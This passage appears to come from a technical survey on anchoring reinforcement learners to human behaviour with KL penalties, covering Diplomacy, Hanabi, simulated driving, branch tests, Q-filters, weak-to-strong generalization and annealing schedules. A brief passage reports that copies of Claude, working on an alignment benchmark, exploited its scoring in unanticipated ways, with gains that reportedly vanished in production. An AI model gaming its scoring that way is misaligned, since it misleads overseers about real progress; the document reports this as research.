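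$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{right})}{\pi^*(\text{left})}=9\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the anchor weight. When the drivers are copies of the same agent, $p$ must also be the learner's own probability of choosing right. At a weight of 0.1, both drivers can settle on the right more than 99.99% of the time. But they can equally settle on the left 99.96% of the time, because each does well by matching the other. Only above a weight of about 0.18 does the left-hand solution disappear. Agents that settle on the left have a nearly perfect record in self-play and fail nine times out of ten with people.

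A weak anchor therefore does not guarantee that the agent will follow human conventions, even if the anchor models them perfectly. A strong anchor does guarantee it in this example, but can also impose the ceiling described earlier. The Diplomacy researchers found a way to use both weak and strong anchors.

### Human anchors in search

Their method grew out of an observation about tree search. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the kind of search AlphaGo made famous already contains an approximate KL penalty. At each step the search explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

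$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the estimated reward, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the network gives the move before searching, $N(a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total count and $c$ is a constant. Trying a move lowers its second term, so after many trials the scores of the moves even out. Setting them equal to a constant $C$ and writing $\pi(a)=N(a)/N$ gives

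$$\pi(a)\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\tau(a)}{C-Q(a)}$$

This is the optimum for a forward KL penalty with a weight of $c/\sqrt N$. A program that searches with a network cloned from people is therefore anchored to them even without an explicit penalty. Quadrupling the amount of search halves the weight of the anchor.

Jacob and colleagues tried different values of $c$ with networks that imitate human players. Maia1900, which imitates chess players rated from 1900 to 1999, predicted 53.2% of their moves without search. With 50 steps of search, it predicted 54.3% at $c=2$ but only 52.4% at $c=0.5$. A Go network trained on professional games predicted 57.8% of moves without search, and 58.5% and 57.1% at the same two settings. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better.

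The gains in prediction are small, but they show that some departures from the clone it is anchored to bring the agent closer to actual people. In most kinds of game, the clone is hundreds of Elo points weaker than the players it imitates, probably because they plan ahead and it does not. A rising KL divergence from the clone therefore does not by itself mean that the agent's behavior is becoming less human.

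Tree search of this kind does not work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues devised *piKL*, short for policy-regularized search with a KL penalty. On each turn of Diplomacy, the version that Bakhtin and colleagues used works as follows:

1. For each player, a policy network proposes up to 30 plausible actions. An action is a full set of orders for that player's units.
2. Each player draws one action from its current policy, and a value network estimates how good the outcome is for everyone.
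3. For every action on a player's list, the program updates $Q$, the average reward that the action would have earned against the others' draws so far.
4. Each player's policy is recomputed from $Q$ and the anchor $\tau$, and the program returns to step 2.

The formula in the last step is

$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right)$$

The term $\kappa$ smooths the early rounds, when the averages are unreliable, and shrinks toward zero. The formula then reduces to the same exponential solution as before, $\tau(a)\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)$. Unlike in a single-agent problem, each player's $Q$ depends on what the others do, so the procedure searches for a set of policies that are each suited to the others. In Diplomacy, the procedure predicted human actions as accurately as the clone and played much better.

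### Diplodocus and the human tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues built their agent, Diplodocus, by giving piKL four anchor weights (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) instead of one. In each round of the calculation, every player draws one of these weights at random. High weights represent players who follow human habits closely, and low weights represent players who mostly pursue the best result. The agent chooses its own action with a weight of 0.0001. Rewards in this game are shares of a total score of 1, so an extra percentage point of expected score justifies only 0.1 nats of departure from the anchor at a weight of 0.1, but 100 nats at a weight of 0.0001.

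The narrow road example shows why this helps. If the agent assumes that other drivers use a weight of 0.5, it predicts that they will choose right 98% of the time. It then chooses right too, no matter how low its own weight is, because that earns the most reward. When people's expectations do not matter, the low weight lets it use moves that few people would make.

The researchers also ran the procedure throughout self-play training, with the human anchor frozen. They trained Diplodocus-Low with weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. They compared these with DORA and with BRBot, which learned the best response to a cloned human policy and had no penalty on its own play.

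In a tournament of 200 games, 62 people played against the four agents. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew one player was a program, but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. The table lists ranks by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. It also lists scores from separate games among programs. Seven equal players would each average a score of 14.3%.

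| Player | Rank | Average score against people | Games | Average score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 | 28% ± 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 | n/a |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 | 13% ± 1 |

The ± figures are standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament does not conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best people, or clearly separate it from BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6 points. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error, so the evidence for using human data at all is much stronger than the evidence for this particular way of using it. The games among programs clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot,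 but five of the eight opponents in that pool used the same family of algorithm as Diplodocus, which may have favored it.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. One expert wrote that DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do, and that in one game it kept leaving itself open to a neighbor who attacked it.

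The training curves help explain DORA's result. During training, the researchers measured each agent's score against six copies of a human-like search program. They also measured how often the agent's most likely action matched the human player's in about 630 games that were not used to train the clone. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while still predicting human actions accurately. DORA moved away from human play and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both measures. So did DNVI, which used the same training as DORA but started from networks cloned from people.

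In the games among programs, DNVI scored 15%, only two percentage points more than DORA. A variant that kept drawing its candidate moves from the cloned network during self-play scored 20%, and the penalized agents scored 28% and 29%. Starting from human demonstrations was enough for the robots in RL-100, but in Diplomacy self-play removed most of the advantage this gave.

### Hanabi, where everyone is on the same team

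Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition, while the card game Hanabi is fully cooperative. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints so that the team can play cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Experienced players rely on agreed meanings, so a hint about one card may mean that the partner should play it immediately.

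Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human partners from about 148,000 games on a Hanabi website. They cloned the players, then improved the clones by self-play with a forward KL penalty toward the original clone. The penalty let the stand-ins recover from unfamiliar situations without losing their conventions. In the two-player game, the clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, compared with 0.1% or fewer for the stand-ins, but the stand-ins were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves.

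The researchers then tested how much anchoring worked best. They trained eight two-player agents from the same clone, changing only the weight $\lambda$, and had each play 5,000 games with a copy of itself. Their objective multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$ and the ordinary training loss by $1-\lambda$, so a weight of 0.13 corresponds to about 0.15 in the standard objective, and 0.70 to about 2.3.

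| Weight λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The learner's best average score in self-play was 23.42, at an anchor weight of 0.13. Pairs of people averaged slightly less in the full data, 23.09, so the learner had reached the performance crossover. Removing the anchor would still have lowered its score. At a weight of 0.70, the learner predicted people's moves almost as well as the clone, whose accuracy was 67.4%, but it also kept some of the clone's tendency to lose everything.

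The agents with weights of 0 and 0.01 scored well above the clone when each played with its own copy, but when paired with the clone, they scored lower than two clones together. Self-play scores alone would not have revealed this problem. Agents with higher weights generally raised the clone's score. The exact best weight is unreliable because the results come from one agent per weight and the partner was a program.

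But cooperating with people does not always require human data. On the challenge's leaderboard for agents that may learn from only a small set of human games, the two-player winner used none. It was trained with off-belief learning, a method designed to keep agents from inventing arbitrary conventions, and averaged 21.0 points with the human stand-ins. Self-play anchored to a clone trained on the small data set averaged 12.8, and ordinary self-play averaged 10.2. The clone itself averaged 2.1, even though it predicted human moves better than the other three agents. With the full data set, an agent trained to respond to a clone reached 22.6, so human data did help once there was enough of it.

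All of these partners were stand-ins for people that used one community's conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that real validation requires games with people. Still, the leaderboard shows that a method with a poor anchor can do worse than a good method with no anchor.

### A little human data for driving

Driving needed far less human data than Hanabi. In the experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues described earlier, simulated drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward did not cover lanes, following distance or giving way. The drivers learned those habits through a penalty, with a constant weight of 0.075, for diverging from the cloned anchor. The whole run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

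With no anchor, the learner's at-fault collision rate was 2.1%. The rate fell to 1.4% with an anchor cloned from 10 minutes of human driving, 0.7% with 30 minutes, 0.6% with 3 hours and 0.8% with 30 hours. The last three results are within the margin of error of one another. The 30-hour anchor was itself a much better driver than the 30-minute one, completing 67% of its drives safely instead of 37%, but the learner, which got its driving skill from self-play, gained little from this. Ten minutes of driving was too little. Including collisions that were not its fault, the learner with that anchor crashed more often than the one with no anchor (3.9% compared with 2.7%).

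The anchor also made collisions less severe. In 10,000 test scenarios, the learner without an anchor caused 213 collisions, and about 50 of them (23%) involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially. An anchored learner caused 62 collisions, and about one of them (2%) was that severe.

In driving, as in Hanabi, the agent that imitated humans most closely was not the best partner. A driving agent trained only to imitate, on 52 days of recordings, scored highest on a standard measure of resemblance to human traffic, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of drives and completed only 65% of them safely.

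The benefit was less clear when other cars could react. In the 200 scenarios with the most interaction, the 30-minute anchor cut the at-fault collision rate from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with simulated cars that brake to keep a safe gap. With the simulated cars, both learners finished about 89% of drives without incident. These cars follow a simple rule and are no more human-like than the recordings, but the smaller reduction suggests that part of the anchor's measured benefit may come from testing in traffic that never yields.

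### A test for practitioners

To decide whether a task needs human-like behavior, a developer can test whether the agent would still succeed if everyone it met expected human conventions. The developer keeps the agent fixed, pairs it first with copies of itself and then with the best available stand-ins for people, and compares the results.

Go doesn't require human-like behavior, because an opponent surprised by the program's moves only plays worse. Human games are therefore a starting aid, and the anchor to them is a candidate for annealing once the learner can find good moves without it. The same is true of StarCraft, though human games may be useful for longer. Diplomacy and Hanabi do require human-like behavior, and both DORA and the unanchored Hanabi agent fail without it. A program that writes proofs for an automatic checker doesn't need human-like behavior to pass the checker, but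 the decision should also account for people who want to follow its reasoning.

Whether a task appears to need human-like behavior can depend on the measure. In the driving experiment, the at-fault collision rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points when the unanchored learner moved from traffic made of its own copies to replayed human traffic, and by about 0.2 points for anchored learners. Counting every collision, the increases were 1.7 points without an anchor and 1.8 points with the 30-minute anchor. Recorded cars can run into a slower driver from behind, which inflates the all-collision figures. Test partners can also affect the result. Clones that stand in for people make mistakes that people would not, and an agent can fail with a clone for that reason alone, so it is worth testing with more than one kind of partner and, where it is safe, with people.

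Failing the test does not mean that everything the agent does should look human. Off-belief learning did well with human-like partners without copying anyone, and Diplodocus anchored its predictions of other players much more tightly than its own moves. For its own moves, it used an anchor weight of 0.01 on the first turn, so that its openings would be varied and resemble those that people play, and 0.0001 on every later turn.

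## Detecting when the anchor starts to cost performance

A developer who allows an agent to depart from human behavior needs to find out when the anchor begins to limit its performance. The developer can compare the agent with its demonstrators to decide when to start checking. Training the agent from the same checkpoint with and without the anchor gives the best evidence, but it takes a lot of compute, so developers also use less reliable signs that require less.

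### Scoring the learner and its demonstrators

Comparing people with the agent is fair only if both face the same task with the same information and controls. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) came close to this. Its demonstrators worked in virtual reality, moving blocks with a simulated robot arm, and they saw the same observations as the agent and acted at the same rate.

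Recordings that leave out failed attempts overstate the demonstrators' skill. In a task that involved stacking six blocks, more than half of the attempts were discarded because the demonstrator knocked the tower over when letting go of a block. A robot that completed 60% of its towers would have been better than those demonstrators but would have looked worse than their recordings. The demonstrators' success rate should therefore include their failures. Demonstrations can also be very easy to outperform. In a task where the arm had to slide a puck to a target out of its reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

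The performance measure also needs to capture improvement beyond human level. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and wiping a board. Cloned policies succeeded in 45% of trials on average, and reinforcement learning raised this to 98.3%. The success rate can barely show further improvement from there, but the number of steps per task, which fell from 113 for the cloned policies to 39, still can. Agreement with human answers is the worst measure because it counts every better-than-human answer as a mistake.

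Developers also need separate scores for each skill, because an agent can surpass its demonstrators on average and still be worse at something they do well. Even a complete set of scores shows only the performance crossover, where the agent surpasses its demonstrators. To find the anchor crossover, where the anchor starts to hurt performance, developers have to change the anchor and measure the effect.

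### The branch test

A branch test starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the learner partway through training. The developer continues training from it in several runs, then scores each run on the true reward. The runs should differ only in the anchor weight, so they need the same amount of practice and the same starting internal state of the training algorithm.

Comparing two branches, one with the anchor and one without, may not be enough to show whether the anchor hurts performance. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained a model that controls a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. Some runs included a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 2,000 demonstrations. The penalty's weight stayed constant at first, then fell to zero by step 300,000. After a million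 steps, the run with no anchor succeeded in 75% of trials under familiar conditions. The anchored runs succeeded in 68% with a starting weight of 0.1, 82% with 0.3 and 93% with 0.6. A developer who had compared only 0 and 0.1 would have concluded that the anchor was harmful. Each setting had only one or two runs, so the dip at 0.1 may be chance, which is another reason not to rely on a single pair of runs.

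The result also depends on what else restrains the learner. *Beyond Imitation*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, found that removing the KL penalty improved performance, probably because the original training data contained few examples of some obstacle layouts. But training without the penalty still limited the size of each update and kept most of the network frozen, so the finding shows only that the penalty was unnecessary on top of those restraints.

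How many test episodes does each branch need? For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). Telling 62% from 66% takes $7.85\times0.46/0.0016$, or about 2,260 episodes per branch. Telling 62% from 82% takes about 75, and 62% from 63% about 37,000.

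Published comparisons often use too few episodes to show whether an anchor is hurting performance. Poyarkov and colleagues compared an anchor whose weight fades with one held constant at 0.6. In unfamiliar conditions, the constant anchor gave 75% success and the fading one 77%. Detecting a difference that small would take about 7,150 episodes per setting, and they ran at most 5,760. In familiar conditions the gap was wider, 86% against 93%, and about 300 episodes would be enough to detect it.

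More episodes give a more precise success rate for one trained network, but repeating the training with a different random seed changes that rate. If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a difference of $d$ points takes about $2\times7.85\,s^2/d^2$ runs per branch, even with unlimited episodes. For a 4-point difference and a standard deviation of 3 points, that is nine runs per branch. The spread can be larger. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 6.4 points across five training runs of its best method on a simulated pick-and-place task, after a million steps. With that spread, detecting a 4-point difference would take about 40 runs per branch.

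Few developers can afford this for a large model, but there are ways to reduce the cost:

- Starting both branches from one checkpoint removes the variation that arose before it, although the answer then applies to that checkpoint and not to the training method in general.
- In a simulator, both branches can face identical starting positions. If they have the same outcome in 90% of them, just under 500 pairs are enough to tell 62% from 66%.
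- A sequential test lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives one for robot success rates that needs close to the fewest possible trials. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives.
- *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures that carry more information than success or failure, which further reduces the number of trials.

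### Comparing individual decisions with the Q-filter

A branch test gives one result for the whole policy, but an anchor can help in some situations and hurt in others. Nair and colleagues devised the *Q-filter*, which compares the learner and its demonstrators one decision at a time.

The method depends on a critic, a second network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The learner practices to raise this estimate, and it also pays a penalty for the squared distance between its actions and the demonstrated ones. Nair and colleagues observed that this penalty, if it always applies, keeps the learner from improving much beyond the demonstrators. The filter therefore applies it selectively:

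$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}=\sum_i\big\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the demonstrated action in situation $s_i$, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the learner's own action there. The last factor is 1 when the critic rates the demonstrated action higher, and 0 otherwise. As the learner improves, more terms become zero. The developer can use the share of zeros as a running estimate of how often the learner's choices have surpassed the demonstrators', at least in situations the demonstrators recorded.

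With the filter, the robot stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for cloning alone. Most of that gain came from combining practice with demonstrations. Removing only the filter slowed learning on this task. On taller towers, the filter's results were mixed and based on one or two runs each.

The filter depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the demonstrated action is truly worth 0.7 and the learner's 0.6, and each of the critic's two estimates has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic then rates the learner's action higher 24% of the time. In practice the errors also favor the learner's actions, because the learner trains to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including some that the critic overrates. The filter therefore tends to stop anchoring the learner too early. Errors are worst at the start of practice. When Nair and colleagues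 cloned a policy and then trained it further with an untrained critic, the first round of training destroyed what the policy had learned.

Later researchers had the same problems. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that switching the penalty on and off tends to make training oscillate. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) got worse results with the filter in every test and suggests the abrupt switching and the critic's early errors as causes. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin, so imitation stops only when the critic rates the learner's action clearly higher than the demonstrator's.

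Zhu and colleagues replaced the switch with a graded weight. They trained ten critics and used the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. One version weights each demonstration by the probability that its action is better:

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,\pi(s))}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\pi^2}}\right)$$

The hats denote averages over the critics, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the standard deviations of their estimates for the two actions, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average estimates are 0.7 and 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the weight is 0.76, whereas the Q-filter would use 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the weight is 0.56. A second version of the weight grows with the size of the advantage and is zero whenever the critics' average estimate is higher for the learner's action.

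On a two-block stacking task, the second version succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 5% for the Q-filter and 14% for a Q-filter that averaged ten critics, so having more critics explains little of the gain. In the hardest test, which gave the learner 1 expert demonstration and 99 random ones, the Q-filter did worse than training with no demonstrations, while both graded versions still worked well. Zhu and colleagues also report that demonstrations sometimes slowed the later stages of learning in highly dexterous tasks, so a graded weight doesn't completely prevent the anchor from hurting performance. All of these tests were simulations.

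*FORCE* trains the critic on the robot's own attempts before the policy starts to change. Without this preparation, performance dropped as soon as practice began, and the robot needed 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80% success at stacking a cube. During practice, the method samples several actions from the current policy in each replayed situation. If the critic rates these higher on average than the recorded action, the policy trains on its own above-average actions. Otherwise, it trains on the recorded one. This filter applies only to the robot's replayed experience. The policy still imitates every action in the expert data, which includes the original demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts, however the critic rates it.

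### Signals inside the training run

The size of the penalty can be a badly misleading sign of how much the anchor reduces performance, though it is the most obvious of the signs that an ordinary training run already produces. For the earlier three-action example, in which the anchor takes the best action only 1% of the time, the table gives the optimal learner's penalty at each weight and how far the learner's average reward falls short of the maximum.

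| Anchor weight β | Penalty paid | Reward lost to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.482 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.435 |
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.208 |
| 0.05 | 0.227 | 0.003 |

A strong anchor keeps the learner close to it, so the penalty for departing from it is smallest where the anchor does the most harm. A small penalty therefore doesn't show that the anchor is harmless. A large penalty can mean that the learner has already moved far from the anchor, but in prolonged training of language models, the penalty can also come to dominate the loss and stall progress, as a later section describes.

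The variation in reward among the learner's own answers to one prompt is more informative. Differentiating the exponential solution shows that cutting the weight by a small fraction $\delta$ raises the average reward by about $\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$. At a weight of 0.1, the variance in the example is 0.057, so a 10% cut should raise the average reward by about 0.057, close to the exact gain of 0.060. At a weight of 1, the formula gives a gain of only 0.0005 for the same cut and doesn't reveal the large gain available at much lower weights. It also assumes that training has reached the optimum and that the reward is accurate.

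A developer can check whether the anchor is hurting performance by finding situations where the learner and the anchor choose differently, trying both choices from the same starting point, and recording which one does better. If the learner's choice usually does better and the penalty still pulls it toward the anchor's, the anchor is probably holding the learner back. Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since a learner that is getting worse also disagrees with the anchor. The test works only where the developer can restart from a given situation and grade the result. It also assumes that the learner can follow up on either choice, which may not be true of an action it has stopped practicing.

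Researchers have tested few of these signals as ways to detect when an anchor is hurting performance. In *FORCE*, the share of training targets that come from the robot's own actions rises as the robot improves, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a gradual shift from imitation to self-improvement. They did not check whether this share predicts what happens when the demonstrations are removed.

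Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly training reward levels off in a broader range of settings, but for a different purpose. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, they trained several families of language models with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards that the models produced themselves. In models that went on to do well on new problems, training reward and test performance rose together for a long time. Models whose reward leveled off quickly had mostly memorized. A fast plateau is therefore a reason to suspect memorization, but it doesn't show that the anchor is the cause. The next section covers methods that adjust the anchor weight automatically, using measurements made during training.

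### When nobody can grade the answers

Every method so far needs a true result for comparison. People may be unable to supply one for a long proof or a million lines of code once the agent is better than they are. Their labels then contain errors, and an agent trained on them may copy the errors even if it could have done better.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by replacing the human with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out what it was capable of. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

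$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's score}}$$

The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling.

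Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task of a reward network. This result matters most for anchored language models because their training often depends on such a network.

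The labels act much like an anchor in these experiments. With unlimited training data, the student would match its supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the usual explanations for students beating their supervisors, along with a larger network and stronger limits on what the student can fit.

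Even without an answer key, comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's limits how much better the student could be, because its accuracy can exceed the supervisor's by at most the share of questions on which they disagree. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions, the student can't be right more than 80% of the time, and at least 20% of its answers repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

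An extra training term reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the recovered share on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

Disagreement between a student and its supervisor can't generally show whether the student is right. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, but only under certain assumptions. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabeled data alone can't show whether training on weak labels helps. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical,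 and only the unseen correct answers differ. The student's mean squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Any method without the correct answers must misjudge at least one of these worlds at least half the time.

The same paper shows that a modest number of correct answers can be enough. The number needed to choose among several supervisors depends on how many there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation. The proofs cover linear learners with squared error, so the exact numbers don't carry over to language models. The results still suggest that a developer should pay for a small set of carefully verified answers before collecting more unverified ones.

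Later experiments have found both larger gains and new problems. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that directly imitating weaker models pulls a stronger student down to a less capable policy and damages abilities it already had. Its method instead applies the difference between a stronger and a weaker model to the student's original version.

In April 2026, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The copies also exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production". Recovering most of the gap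 on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated a small model's errors. Their student models were also trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman skills.

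### Consistency checks

An auditor who doesn't have the correct answers can still check whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of those numbers is wrong, whatever the event is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to tasks where people can't judge the answers directly. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse in some years, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

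To test whether an anchor is hurting performance, a developer could run the same consistency checks on branches with different anchor weights. More contradictions in one branch would be good evidence of a problem there, but fewer would be much weaker evidence of skill, because an agent can be consistently wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an earlier test in which consistency across rewordings of a question had little or no correlation with accuracy.

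In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that 60% of wrong answers to finance questions were highly consistent when the researchers varied the question, and most of those never changed at all. An anchored agent that has learned a common human misconception will probably repeat it however an auditor phrases the question, so consistency checks are least likely to catch the kind of error that a human anchor tends to preserve.

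### False alarms

An unanchored branch can score higher because it has learned to exploit the proxy reward. At the optimum, lowering the anchor weight never reduces the measured reward, so a branch test scored on the training reward would always favor removing the anchor. The score has to come from a measure the learner did not train on. Plotting reward against KL distance can help show where the proxy and the true reward diverge, as a later section explains.

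A real gain can also be temporary. Poyarkov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos of people. Without its KL penalty, the agent improved at first and then collapsed, which its developers attributed to forgetting skills it had not yet needed. A branch test that ended during the early progress would have favored removing the anchor. An agent may also get worse before it gets better, so a test that ends during the decline could wrongly favor keeping the anchor. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a temporary anchor to prevent this kind of early collapse. A developer should fix the length of the test in advance and continue well past the first improvement or decline.

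An average can hide the loss of a skill. Poyarkov and colleagues compared two unanchored runs after a million steps, only one of which had started from the clone of the demonstrations. In unfamiliar conditions, the run that started from the clone succeeded in 69% of trials on average, against 64% for the other. It did better with unfamiliar images and instructions, but when the task required unfamiliar movements it succeeded in only 51% of trials, against 67%. Its overall lead also depended on how many test environments each category contained, and weighting the three categories equally shrinks it from 5 points to about 1.

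Scoring many skills separately makes false alarms more likely. The benchmark has 15 unfamiliar environments. If a developer tested each one at the 5% level and the branches were equally good, the chance of at least one apparent difference would be 54%, assuming independent tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by 15 lowers the overall risk to about 5%, but each environment then needs about 1.8 times as many episodes to detect the same difference as reliably.

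## Phasing out the anchor in simulated agents and robots

Once an anchor starts to reduce performance, a developer can remove it at once, lower its weight gradually (*annealing*), or use the demonstrators' policy for something other than a penalty. Most of the evidence on how quickly to anneal comes from simulations, because few people can repeat a long run on a physical robot to compare half a dozen schedules.

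### A learner held back by its teacher

*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) has the clearest comparison of schedules, though its anchor was a trained agent rather than a model of people. A small network trained for 10 billion frames on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as remembering the way through a maze or tagging opponents with a laser, and then served as the teacher. A larger network started from scratch and was penalized for differing from the teacher in the situations that the larger network itself reached. The penalty was a cross-entropy, which pushes the learner in the same direction as a forward KL divergence.

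The score on each task is capped at 100, which represents human performance, so the experiment can show a learner passing its teacher but not how far it passes people. The teacher's final score was 39.7. The table gives the larger network's average score under each schedule. "Total anchoring" is the average anchor weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, for which the anchor applied.

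| Anchor weight | Total anchoring | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
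| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| Tuned automatically | varied | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight of 1, the learner ended only 1.5 points above its teacher, although the same network reached 51.9 with no anchor. But early in training, after 1 billion frames, every anchored learner scored between 39 and 42, well ahead of the unanchored one, and those scores gave no indication of which schedule would end up best or worst.

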